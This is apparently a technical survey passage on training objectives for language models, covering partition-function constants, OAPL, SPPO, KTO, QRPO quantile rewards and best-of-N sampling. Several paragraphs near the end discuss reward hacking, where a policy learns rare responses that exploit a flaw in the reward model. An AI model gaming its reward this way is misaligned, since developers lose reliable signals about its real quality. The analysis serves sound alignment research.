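|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.5% | not run |
| Mean-reward loss, best β | 19.6% | 44.0% |

Reusing each batch made the mean-reward loss about 4.5 times faster per token than the policy gradient that needed fresh responses. Its scores on the smaller model ranged from 17.6% to 19.6% depending on β, so its lead over that policy gradient is too small to be meaningful. It clearly beats GRPO, but GSPO matches it on the larger model.

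The loss with the estimated partition function was unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β. This is strong evidence against estimating Z from 15 other responses, but it doesn't show that the correct constant would fail, because that constant wasn't available in any run. At small β, though, even the correct constant gives targets of very different sizes for correct and failed responses. The target for a correct response is a gain of log(1/p), which is 4.6 at a pass rate of 1%, while the target for a failure is approximately −1/β. With β = 0.005 and rewards of 0 and 1, the failure target is about −195.

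### Lowering the mean further

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, applied the same equation to OAPL and other methods that train on old responses without importance weights. They show that the sign of κ depends on S, the sum of the probabilities that the targets imply:

S = E_π_old[ exp(A(y)/β) ]

With the correct constant, S is 1, κ is zero and the solution is π*. If the constant is too low, S is greater than 1 and κ is positive, so the policy responds less strongly to high rewards than the targets do. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism. If the constant is too high, κ is negative, and the policy must exceed its targets for the probabilities to sum to one.

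In their analysis, OAPL with a single β has a negative κ. This is compatible with the second section's result that log Ẑ is too low on average, because OAPL computes Ẑ from the same responses it trains on. A correct response's group always contains at least one success, the response itself, so its constant is higher than average. The average of exp(A/β) within each group is exactly 1, but over many groups the loss fits each response's average target. The exponential of an average is less than the average of the exponentials, so S is below 1.

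For p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and groups of eight, S is about 0.65. Sakhi and colleagues describe policies in this regime as more aggressive than the usual KL-regularised solution. They are more aggressive than the averaged targets, but not always more aggressive than π*. In this example, the best fit has a pass rate of 41%, compared with 99.5% for π*, because averaging over groups has already shrunk the gap between the targets for correct and failed responses. Sakhi and colleagues also object, more generally, that ρ changes with A/β at the rate ρ/(1 + κρ), so when κ is negative and κρ approaches −1, a small error in the target causes a very large change in the policy.

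This analysis accounts for the two strengths in OAPL. Choosing β₁ much larger than β₂ brings the constant close to the mean reward, far below V* at strength β₂, and makes κ positive. Sakhi and colleagues propose to get the same effect without the extra setting by using

A_i = r_i − r̄ + β

which amounts to lowering the constant from r̄ to r̄ − β. They prove that κ is then at least 1. At κ = 1 the ratio ρ is W(exp(A/β)), which is a convex function of A. Its average is therefore at least its value at the average of A, and that value is W(e) = 1. If the probabilities sum to more than 1 at κ = 1, a larger κ is needed to bring the sum down.

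The shift makes each round of training raise pass rates even less. In the idealised calculation at β = 0.1, one round raises a problem's pass rate from 1% to 8% instead of 26%, or from 10% to 56% instead of 75%.

Sakhi and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four responses per problem. With the generator 32 steps behind, their version kept learning at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's reward fell and its entropy collapsed at the smaller values. Their version was also more stable at lags of 128 and 256 steps. But they ran OAPL with one β, whereas Ritter and colleagues had used two, so the test doesn't show an advantage over the two-β version. They also didn't include the plain mean reward in the comparison. At β = 0.001 the shift changes the constant by 0.001, while the rewards for correct and failed responses differ by 1, so most of the benefit at that setting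 probably comes from using the mean.

The shift does matter when every response in a group earns the same reward. The plain mean would give each response a target log-ratio of zero, but the shift makes it 1, so the loss raises the probability of every sampled response even if all of them are wrong.

### Constants chosen without estimating anything

The crudest option is to drop the constant and use r alone as the target for h, which is β times the log-ratio. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target log-ratio is 0 for failures and 1/β for correct responses. The equation for κ still applies. At β = 0.1, a problem with a 1% pass rate rises to 22%, close to the result with the mean, but one at 50% rises only to 87%, compared with 99.7% with the mean. The result also changes if a constant is added to every reward, which subtracting the mean prevents.

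Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu and co-authors proposed in 2024, fixes the constant at one half. Its reward is a win rate w(y), the probability that a judge prefers y to a random response from the current policy. The loss is

( w(y) − 1/2 − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

SPPO uses the mean reward as its constant, which it can set without sampling. Two responses from the same policy are equally likely to win, so the average win rate over the policy's own responses is exactly one half on every prompt. Z(x) also depends on how widely the win rates spread. If every response has a win rate of one half, V* is one half too. If half of the responses always beat the other half, and responses within each half are evenly matched, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and V* approaches 3/4 as β shrinks. Unless all the win rates are equal, SPPO's solution is again the one with the added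 χ² penalty. The individual win rates still have to come from comparisons with other responses.

KTO, which Ethayarajh and co-authors proposed in 2024, starts from a single response with a good or bad label. It compares the response's reward with the average reward of the policy under training. At the optimal policy, r = h + V*, and the average reward is V* + β KL(π*‖π_ref). Subtracting one from the other removes V*:

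r(x,y) − E_π*[r] = h(y) − β KL(π*‖π_ref)

Z(x) cancels even with only one response, but a KL divergence takes its place, and this also differs between prompts. KTO estimates it with a single value z for the whole batch. To compute z, it pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch and averages the log-ratios, setting z to zero if the average is negative. Apart from optional weights on the two labels, the loss is 1 − σ(h − z) for a good response and 1 − σ(z − h) for a bad one, where σ is the logistic function, as in DPO.

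An error in z does different damage from an error in V*, because KTO has no finite target to displace. Suppose a share g of users label a response good, and let s = σ(h − z). The expected loss with equal weights is

g(1 − s) + (1 − g)s

This is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at one end. The loss keeps falling as h grows if more than half of the users like the response, and as h decreases if fewer than half do. A response that 51% of users like has the same ideal value of s as one that 99% like, so KTO doesn't recover π* even with perfect data and the right z. The reference point z determines which examples affect training most, because the logistic curve is steepest at h = z. Responses near that point have the largest gradients, and those far from it have almost none.

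## How do reward quantiles make the partition function exact?

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, changes the reward, whereas the methods described so far keep it and cancel, learn or approximate its constant. Z(x) depends only on the distribution of the reference policy's rewards, which is normally unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. QRPO replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's rewards. These ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, whatever the original rewards were, so we can calculate Z once with a simple integral and use the result for every prompt.

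### A reward with a known distribution

For a given prompt x, let F(r) be the probability that a response sampled from π_ref earns a reward of at most r. The quantile reward of a response y is

q(x,y) = F( r(x,y) )

A response with a quantile reward of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy π_ref's responses to the same prompt. The response can come from any source, including a person or a stronger model, but the responses it is compared with must come from π_ref.

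To find the distribution of q, assume that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Sample y from π_ref, pick any number α between 0 and 1, and let r_α be the reward at which F(r_α) = α. Because F is increasing, q(x,y) ≤ α exactly when r(x,y) ≤ r_α. Therefore

P( q(x,y) ≤ α ) = P( r(x,y) ≤ r_α ) = F(r_α) = α

A quantity that is at most α with probability α, for every α in [0,1], is uniformly distributed on [0,1]. For example, for any prompt, hard or easy, a tenth of the reference policy's responses are in the top tenth of its responses to that prompt.

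The continuity assumption is never exactly true because the possible responses are countable, so F rises in steps. The height of each step is the total reference probability of the responses with that reward. When a reward model produces real numbers, ties are rare and the steps are usually tiny, so the uniform distribution is a good approximation. The approximation is poor for pass/fail rewards because F has only two steps.

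### The constant and the loss

For a uniform reward, the average of exp(q/β) under π_ref is an integral over the interval from 0 to 1:

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

The prompt doesn't appear in this formula. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

β log Z_q = 1 + β log β + β log( 1 − exp(−1/β) )

The last term is about −0.000005 at β = 0.1 and even smaller for smaller β. Matrenok and colleagues leave it out of their algorithm and use 1 + β log β. This approximation is accurate at the values of β that developers normally choose, but not at very large ones. At β = 1 it gives 1, while the correct value is 0.54.

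The loss is the single-response regression from the first section, with the quantile in place of the reward and a known number in place of the unknown constant:

loss(x,y) = ( q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

If the loss is zero for every response, the policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(q(x,y)/β) / Z_q, which is the exact optimum for the quantile reward. It generally isn't optimal for the original reward, because quantiles preserve the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. Any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward, such as multiplying it by ten, leaves every quantile unchanged, so a given β has the same effect whatever the scale of the reward model.

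### The algorithm

Nobody knows F exactly either, so QRPO estimates each quantile by comparing the training response with a small sample from the reference policy. The offline version has four steps.

1. For each prompt, sample n responses from π_ref and score them with the reward function.
2. For each training response y, compute and store its reward and its log-probability under π_ref.
3. Estimate the quantile of y as the share of the n reference rewards that are no higher than its own reward:

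   q̂(x,y) = (1/n) Σ_j 1{ r_j ≤ r(x,y) }

   where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
4. Start π_θ at π_ref and use gradient descent to minimise the average over the dataset of

   ( q̂(x,y) − 1 − β log β − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

The first three steps happen once, before training. The training loop then needs no new samples, no value network and no second training response for the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. For 50,000 prompts, a developer using three reference responses per prompt would generate and score 150,000 responses, while using a thousand per prompt would take 50 million. The developer can train on the reference responses too, since they already have scores.

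The reference responses have to come from π_ref's unmodified distribution, so Matrenok and colleagues sampled them at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. In early experiments, the more conservative sampling settings that chat systems often use made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse.

Like the sampling estimate of Z(x), QRPO needs a reward function that can score new text, so a dataset with one human-rated response per prompt is not enough.

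### Which responses become more likely

At β = 0.1, the constant β log Z_q is 0.770. Subtracting it from the quantile gives the regression target, and exp(target/β) is the factor by which the response's probability should change. With ten reference rewards, the possible cases include:

| Reference rewards matched or beaten | Estimated quantile | Target | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
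| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.0005 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.35 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 10 |

A response of median quality should lose more than nine tenths of its probability. The optimal policy has a mean quantile of 0.9, so it rarely produces responses of that quality. Subtracting the policy's penalty of 0.13 from 0.9 gives 0.77, the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach with this reward.

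Substituting the small-β approximation into exp(target/β) gives

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≈ (1/β) exp( −(1 − q)/β )

No response should therefore become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The factor by which each response's probability should change averages 1 over the reference policy's own responses, so one policy can meet all the targets at once. The mean-reward constants in the previous section didn't have this property.

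Training starts with every log-ratio at zero, so the first update raises a response's probability if its target is positive and lowers it if the target is negative. The target is positive when the response's quantile is above 1 − β log(1/β). Quantiles are uniformly distributed under the reference policy, so a fraction β log(1/β) of its responses are above this threshold.

| β | Threshold | Share of reference responses that should gain probability | Largest increase |
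|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000-fold |

If the training data are samples from the reference policy, most of them should therefore become less likely, and a weaker penalty makes this more pronounced. Practitioners have often worried when DPO lowers the probability of even the preferred responses. Matrenok and colleagues argue that this is normal when β is very small, because the target policy then puts most of its probability on responses better than those in the data.

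They checked this on a dataset with a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. The preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91, and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.77, the targets imply that log-probabilities should rise by an average of 1.4 for preferred responses and fall by an average of 3.2 for rejected ones. In training, the preferred responses did become more likely, after an initial dip, and the rejected ones less likely. For β between 0.0001 and 0.01, the threshold is above 0.91, and both kinds became less likely. These results support the idea that the thresholds predict the direction of change, at least on average, but the direction alone doesn't show that the policy came close to π*.

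*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, adopts a length-normalised version of QRPO, in which the penalty depends on the response because β is divided by the response's number of tokens. If β is 10 before the division, a 100-token response has an effective strength of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.77, while a 1,000-token response has an effective strength of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.954. The longer response needs a better rank before its probability rises, but its probability can rise 100-fold, compared with 10-fold for the shorter response.

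If length and reward are unrelated under the reference policy, the quantiles are uniform among responses of any given length. The implied probabilities then still sum to one, provided the constant uses the same effective strength. If longer responses tend to score higher, their quantiles are concentrated near 1 and the sum exceeds one, so the constant is no longer exact.

### The error in an estimated quantile

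QRPO removes the error in the constant but introduces one in the reward. Each comparison with a reference reward comes out in the training response's favour with probability q, so the estimate q̂ is the share of successes in n independent trials. Its mean is q and its standard deviation is

std(q̂) = sqrt( q(1 − q)/n )

With ten reference responses, this is 0.16 for a median response and 0.095 for one at the 90th percentile.

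The quantile estimate enters the target directly, without passing through a logarithm, so the target is correct on average even with a single reference response (n = 1). For example, at β = 0.1, a training response with a true quantile of 0.9 scores higher than the reference response nine times in ten, which gives a target of 0.23, and lower one time in ten, which gives −0.77. The average is 0.13, the same as the exact target. The sampling estimate log Ẑ is not correct on average.

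Averaging the squared loss over the possible reference samples shows why an unbiased target is enough in principle. Let h be β times the log-ratio, as before. Then

E[ ( q̂ − β log Z_q − h )² ] = ( q − β log Z_q − h )² + q(1 − q)/n

The extra term doesn't depend on the policy, so the noise doesn't move the minimum.

In practice, though, the developer draws the reference responses once and reuses them, so the error in each target stays the same throughout training. Errors cancel only across many prompts that the model treats in similar ways. If the model could memorise each target, it would learn the errors as well. With n = 1 and β = 0.1, training would push it to make every winning response ten times as likely as under the reference policy. On average half of the reference policy's responses would win, so the implied probabilities would sum to about 5. With ten reference responses the sum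 would be about 1.4. The unbiasedness of q̂ therefore helps only if the policy generalises, as the value network in DRO-V also had to do.

Using reference responses as training data can introduce a small bias, because a response always matches its own reward. If it remains in its own comparison group, the average quantile estimate is q + (1 − q)/n instead of q. In Matrenok and colleagues' coding experiment, the training responses came from the same 20 samples that supplied the reference rewards. With 20 samples, the bias for a median response is 0.025, which at β = 0.01 makes its target probability about 12 times too high. The inflated target is still tiny, because the correct one is roughly 10²⁰ times lower than the response's reference probability. Leaving each response out of its own comparison group removes the bias.

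Matrenok and colleagues claim that estimating quantiles gives far less noise than estimating Z(x). They compare the two for Gaussian rewards with ten reference samples, using the formula for the standard deviation of log Ẑ from the second section. At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an error of about 10²⁰ in the target, against at most 0.16 for the quantile. However, the formula doesn't hold for so few samples. The best of ten rewards is typically about μ + 1.5, so the estimate of β log Z falls about 3.5 short of the true value, μ + 5, which is still a very large error but far smaller than 10²⁰.

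Their comparison also uses the same β for two rewards that call for very different amounts of change. With Gaussian rewards at σ/β = 10, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 50 from the reference. With quantile rewards, the divergence is about log(1/β) − 1, which is only 1.3 at β = 0.1. To compare the estimates fairly, we can give the Gaussian problem a larger β, so that its optimal policy is also at a divergence of 1.3. This happens at σ/β = 1.6. The errors in the target log-ratio are then:

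| Quantity estimated from n reference samples | Standard deviation of the target log-ratio, for large n |
|---|---|
| Z(x), Gaussian rewards | 3.5/√n |
| Quantile of a median response | 5/√n |
| Quantile of a response at the 90th percentile | 3/√n |

These are about the same, so most of the large reduction in noise comes from requiring a much smaller change in the policy. Quantiles still help when samples are few, because the estimated quantile is unbiased for any n, whereas log Ẑ is too low on average. With one sample, log Ẑ is too low by an average of 1.3 in this Gaussian problem, which would make the implied probabilities too large by a factor of 3.7 in geometric mean.

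If rewards are already uniform, estimating Z(x) directly can be less noisy than estimating quantiles. At β = 0.1, the error in β log Ẑ is about 0.2/√n for large n, and the error in an estimated quantile is larger than this for responses between roughly the 4th and 96th percentiles. QRPO's advantage is greatest when the original rewards have a long right tail, because the quantile compresses that tail into a short interval.

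A small β also amplifies QRPO's errors in the quantile, because the target log-ratio divides them by β. At β = 0.01 with ten reference responses, a response at the 90th percentile has an error of 9.5 in its target log-ratio. Reducing this to 1 would take 900 reference responses. The best responses, whose quantiles are within about β of 1, need fewer. With n reference responses, their error is roughly 1/sqrt(βn), so reducing it to 1 takes about 1/β reference responses, or 100 at β = 0.01.

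The estimate also has limited resolution. With n reference rewards, q̂ can take only n + 1 values, and every response with a higher reward than all n gets the maximum target. With n = 20, about 4.8% of the reference policy's responses would get that target, while only 0.7% should gain probability at β = 0.001. Training would therefore raise the probability of many responses that should become less likely.

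Matrenok and colleagues say that one to three reference responses are enough for a high-quality offline dataset, and the error formula helps to explain why. If a stronger model wrote the training responses and a typical one has a quantile of 0.99, a single comparison puts that response on the correct side of the threshold at β = 0.1 in 99% of cases. But it also gives nearly all these responses the same target, so the reward does little to separate a good response from an excellent one.

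### Other functions of the quantile

The plain quantile treats a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile as equal to a rise from the 90th to the 100th. A developer who wants a different shape can apply an increasing function f to the quantile. Because q is uniform, the partition function for the new reward f(q) is

Z_f = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

This is again one number for all prompts. If the integral has no closed form, one can evaluate it numerically before training. Matrenok and colleagues derive closed forms for several functions, including those below. The last column gives the threshold from each formula at β = 0.1, converted back to a quantile.

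| f(t) | Partition function | Quantile above which probability rises, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| t | β( exp(1/β) − 1 ) | 0.77 |
| log t | β/(1 + β) | 0.79 |
| t² | ( √(πβ)/2 ) erfi(1/√β) | 0.84 |
| √t | 2β( β + (1 − β) exp(1/β) ) | 0.69 |
| Φ⁻¹(t) | exp( 1/(2β²) ) | 0.9999997 |

Here erfi is the imaginary error function, which is available in numerical software, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a quantile into the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. The logarithm is easy to verify because exp(log(t)/β) = t^(1/β), so the integral is 1/(1/β + 1) = β/(1 + β). The logarithm also connects QRPO to best-of-N sampling, although Matrenok and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

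Much of the variation among the first four rows comes from scale. When β is small, the optimal policy depends mainly on how steeply f rises near t = 1, because it puts most of its probability there. The slope at t = 1 is 1 for t and log t, 2 for t², and 1/2 for √t. Matrenok and colleagues therefore recommend scaling β in proportion to the slope. With β = 0.2 for t² and 0.05 for √t, the four thresholds all lie between 0.75 and 0.79. Matrenok and colleagues also prove that, after this adjustment, the optimal policies for such functions become identical as β shrinks to zero.

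The function f must also give a finite Z_f. An upper bound on f guarantees this, as a cap on the reward did in the second section, but f can also be unbounded. For example, Φ⁻¹(t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, but slowly enough that exp(Φ⁻¹(t)/β) has a finite average, so its partition function is finite. The function −log(1 − t), which turns uniform quantiles into exponentially distributed rewards, grows faster, and its partition function is infinite for every β ≤ 1.

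The row for Φ⁻¹ has the same Gaussian problem as the second section, except that Z is now exact. Knowing Z exactly doesn't provide the extremely rare responses above the threshold, and 20 samples are still too few to measure their quantiles. The plain quantile works with small samples partly because its target isn't as far into the tail.

The exact constant is also computed for the true quantile, and if f is non-linear, using an estimate q̂ instead makes the target biased again. For f(t) = t² and n reference responses, the average of q̂² is q² + q(1 − q)/n. With ten reference responses and a true quantile of 0.5, this is 0.275 instead of 0.25. With one reference response, q̂ is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The training data then contain plain quantile rewards, whose constant at β = 0.1 is 0.770, but the loss subtracts the constant for t², which is 0.706. This makes all the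 implied probabilities 1.9 times as large as they should be.

The logarithm has a worse problem, because log 0 is undefined. With three reference responses, a median response loses to all of them one time in eight, and its target would then be minus infinity. The inverse normal function is infinite at both 0 and 1, so a response that beats every reference response would also have an infinite target. Replacing the estimate k/n, for k wins out of n, with (k + 1)/(n + 1) avoids zero, but the average target still differs from the true one. With one reference response and a true quantile of 0.5, the logarithm of the adjusted estimate averages −0.35, while log 0.5 is −0.69.

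## What changes when a reward is replaced by its quantile?

QRPO's partition function is exact, but it is for a different problem from the one in the first section. The policy that solves QRPO's problem, the quantile solution, therefore generally differs from the original solution, which is optimal for the reward itself.

With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, the original solution raises the mean reward by 10, and the quantile solution raises it by about 1.5. Most of this gap comes from scale, because the same β allows much less change when the reward can't exceed 1. The quantile solution has a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference, and no policy at that divergence could raise the mean reward by more than 1.6. QRPO's target therefore achieves about 93% of the largest gain possible at that divergence in this example.

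### A win rate instead of a reward

Averaging the quantile over a policy's responses gives the share of comparisons with fresh reference responses that the policy wins, which is its win rate against the reference. QRPO's objective is therefore

win rate against π_ref − β KL(π‖π_ref)

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) call nearly the same quantity the calibrated reward, but count a tie as half a win. They point out that using it in the standard KL-regularised problem maximises the win rate, which is also the objective behind IPO. At β = 0.1, QRPO's optimal policy wins 90% of comparisons with the reference.

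The limit of about 1/β on how many times likelier a single response can become also applies to any group of responses. If a certain kind of answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses, it can make up at most 10% of the optimal policy's at β = 0.1, however much better it is than the rest. The original solution has no such limit, and a large enough reward would give that kind of answer almost all the probability.

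### Best-of-N sampling

The log-quantile version of QRPO has a solution that developers already use without any training. Suppose we draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the best. A particular response is kept if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability q^(N−1) when there are no ties. Any of the N draws could be the one that produced it, so

π_BoN(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · N q^(N−1)

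With log q as the reward, the partition function is β/(1 + β), so the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (1 + 1/β) q^(1/β)

The log-quantile solution and best-of-N sampling are the same policy if N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, N is 11 and the log-quantile solution's partition function is 1/11.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira et al., 2024) used log-quantiles before QRPO. Both methods train a model to write best-of-N responses in a single attempt, since sampling N responses for every user is expensive. The training target is the best-of-N distribution, derived from the sampling procedure. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimises KL(π_θ‖π_BoN) with PPO. *BOND* combines that divergence with its reverse, KL(π_BoN‖π_θ), and minimising the reverse amounts to supervised training on the winning responses. Both methods generate responses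 from the model during training, which QRPO doesn't need to do.

The plain quantile leads to almost the same policy as best-of-N for good responses and a more lenient one for bad responses:

| Quantile of the response | Probability multiplied by, plain quantile at β = 0.1 | Probability multiplied by, best-of-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

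Best-of-11 has a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the plain-quantile solution, because the two policies differ mainly on responses that both rarely produce. The optimal policies for functions of the quantile with the same non-zero slope at 1 converge as β shrinks, because each function is nearly a straight line over the short interval where the policy puts most of its probability. Matrenok and colleagues show that the divergence between any two of these policies shrinks at least in proportion to β.

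The convergence is faster than the term proportional to β in Matrenok and colleagues' formula suggests. At β = 0.01, the divergence between best-of-101 and the plain-quantile solution is 0.0002, about 80 times smaller than at β = 0.1. The term proportional to β reverses sign if the two functions swap places, but a KL divergence can't be negative in either direction, so the term must be zero. This leaves terms of order β².

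The choice of function matters more if the developer plans to sample several responses from the trained model. Balashankar and colleagues proved that for any such sampling procedure, the best policy solves the standard problem with some transformation of the reward. They designed transformations for best-of-N and for worst-of-N, which represents an attacker who keeps trying a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. Compared with other training methods, the transformations improved win rates under the two procedures by 3–8%.

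This agreement between functions of the quantile doesn't bring the solution closer to the one for the original reward. Amini and colleagues note that best-of-N is not generally optimal for the original reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N and the optimal solution become equivalent for very long responses, but only under simplifying assumptions and when N grows exponentially with response length.

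### Losing the size of an improvement

Suppose three reference responses score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A response that scores 0.61 and one that scores 6 both beat all three, so both get an estimated quantile of 1 and the same regression target. More reference samples don't fully solve this, because even exact quantiles ignore the distances between rewards. If 1% of the reference policy's responses score about 10 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution for the original reward at β = 1 gives the high-scoring responses 99% of the probability. The solution for the quantile reward at β = 0.1 gives them 9.5%, and would still give them 9.5% if they scored only 1.01.

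A smaller β would raise that share, but it would also apply to prompts where the best responses are hardly better than the others. If rewards on a prompt are spread evenly over an interval of width w, the quantile is (r − r_min)/w, and exp(q/β) is proportional to exp(r/(wβ)), so the quantile solution is the original solution with a penalty of strength wβ. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51, QRPO at β = 0.1 behaves like the original problem at β = 0.001. It makes the top responses ten times as likely for an improvement of less than 0.01, which may be reward model error. Like DPO, QRPO loses the size of reward gaps, although it doesn't use preferences.

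In return, β has the same effect whatever the scale of the rewards. When Matrenok and colleagues moved from chat to coding, where reward differences are about ten times as large, they raised REBEL's range of β tenfold to account for the larger rewards and tenfold again because they wanted smaller changes to the policy. For QRPO, they needed only the second increase.

Quantiles also limit the effect of extreme scores. Suppose one reference response in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets an extremely high score. The original solution may produce this response almost every time, while the quantile solution at β = 0.1 produces it at most once in 1,000 responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes log-quantiles more robust to such exploitation, known as reward hacking, and Balashankar and colleagues report that calibrating rewards reduced it in their experiments. However,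 the exploit still ranks above every response that doesn't use the flaw, so training makes it more likely. The same limit applies to an excellent response that is equally rare, because a quantile can't distinguish it from the exploit.

Amini and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward fairly directly, using PPO for both. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, varied the strength of the penalty, and identified the trained models that no other fine-tuned model beat on both quality and closeness to the reference. The best-of-N objective produced half of these models, whether quality meant win rate or average reward. PPO on the original reward produced 4% in one comparison and 33% in the other. No policy at the same divergence can have a higher average reward than the exact solution of the original problem, so the best-of-N objective's advantage on average reward must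 come from easier training. These results show that discarding reward magnitudes need not hurt in practice, but they come from a small model on a narrow task.

### When responses beat every reference sample

Quantiles become less informative as responses improve. If one response beats 99.9% of the reference policy's responses and another beats 99.99%, their exact quantiles differ by 0.0009. At β = 0.1, the better response's probability should increase by a factor only about 1% larger than the other's. With a practical number of reference samples, both quantiles would usually be estimated as 1. Matrenok and colleagues list this saturation as a limitation and suggest training in several rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference.

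Updating the reference works because it spreads out the highest quantiles. After a round of training at β = 0.1, a response whose quantile was q under the old reference has a quantile of about exp(−(1 − q)/β) under the new one. A quantile of 0.99 becomes 0.905, and 0.999 becomes 0.990. Training can therefore distinguish responses whose quantiles were previously almost equal. The developer can keep the training responses, but has to generate and score new reference responses and recompute the stored log-probabilities.

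Sessa and colleagues tested a moving reference on a summarisation task. Runs with a fixed reference and N = 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, sooner when N was smaller. Runs that used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and updated the reference every 1,000 steps continued to improve, with essentially the same trade-off between log-quantile and divergence. The fixed runs probably stopped because they had come close to their target policy. A moving reference addresses this problem and also that of saturated quantiles, which can remove useful information from the data before training begins.

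### What repeated rounds add up to

Matrenok and colleagues claim that N rounds at strength β, with the reference updated after each, lead to the same policy as one round at β/N. Their proof uses the same calculation as for REBEL's repeated rounds and is correct if the reward stays fixed.

It doesn't hold if the developer recomputes the quantiles from each new reference, because the reward then changes between rounds. Log-quantiles make the difference easy to calculate. After a first round of best-of-N, the probability that a response from the new policy has an old quantile of at most q is q^N, since all N draws must fall below q. The response's new quantile is therefore q' = q^N. A second round multiplies its probability by N(q')^(N−1), so over both rounds the factor is

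N q^(N−1) · N q^(N(N−1)) = N² q^(N²−1)

This is best-of-N², as Sessa and colleagues observe. If the quantiles stay fixed, the second round multiplies by q^(N−1) again and the result is best-of-(2N − 1). Starting from β = 0.1, or N = 11, the results are:

| Rounds | Fixed quantiles | β for the same result in one round | Recomputed quantiles | β for the same result in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
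| 1 | best-of-11 | 0.1 | best-of-11 | 0.1 |
| 2 | best-of-21 | 0.05 | best-of-121 | 0.008 |
| 3 | best-of-31 | 0.033 | best-of-1,331 | 0.0008 |

Plain quantiles follow the same pattern. The largest possible increase in probability after k rounds is about k/β with fixed quantiles and (1/β)^k with recomputed ones. Keeping the old quantiles would make the β/N rule correct but would also keep the saturation that the new reference was meant to remove.

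The difference matters for a developer who replaces DPO with QRPO in a training process. Matrenok and colleagues suggest this replacement for processes like Llama 3's, which used several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. Recomputing the quantiles could move the policy much further from the starting model than the β/N rule predicts. It also weakens the protection against rare exploits. If the exploit described above remains the highest-scoring kind of response, its share of the optimal policy's responses grows from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 61% over four rounds. With fixed quantiles, it would reach only 0.4%.

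### Tied and pass/fail rewards

The uniform distribution, and with it QRPO's universal constant, requires rewards with few ties. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and half of the reference policy's responses are correct. A failure scores at least as high as the other failures, so its quantile is 0.5, and a correct response has a quantile of 1. At β = 0.1,

β log Z = 0.1 × log( 0.5 exp(5) + 0.5 exp(10) ) = 0.931

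Correct responses should therefore become exp((1 − 0.931)/0.1), or about 2, times as likely, which raises the pass rate from 50% to 99%. The uniform formula instead gives a constant of 0.770, which would make correct responses ten times as likely. This is impossible, because their total probability would be 5.

On harder problems, the uniform formula can also reverse the direction of training. With a pass rate of 1%, a failure has a quantile of 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.770. The loss would then push the model toward making every failure nine times as likely.

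Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula for rewards with only a few possible values r₁, …, r_K:

Z_q(x) ≈ Σ_i P̂(r_i|x) exp( F̂(r_i)/β ), where F̂(r_i) = Σ_{r_j ≤ r_i} P̂(r_j|x)

Here P̂(r_i|x) is the share of sampled reference responses that earn reward r_i. The formula is correct if these shares are accurate, but the constant again depends on the prompt and must be estimated. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this formula when the reward has fewer than ten possible values, and expect the uniform formula to be a decent approximation otherwise. They leave pass/fail rewards to future work and describe the effect of noise with such rewards as an open question.

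Even with the correct constant, the quantile of a pass/fail reward can be a poor training signal. If the pass rate is p, a failure has a quantile of 1 − p and a correct response has a quantile of 1, so they differ by only p. The quantile reward multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(p/β), while the original reward multiplies them by exp(1/β). On a problem with a 1% pass rate, the correct solutions are the most valuable examples in the data, but their quantile is only 0.01 higher than that of the failures.

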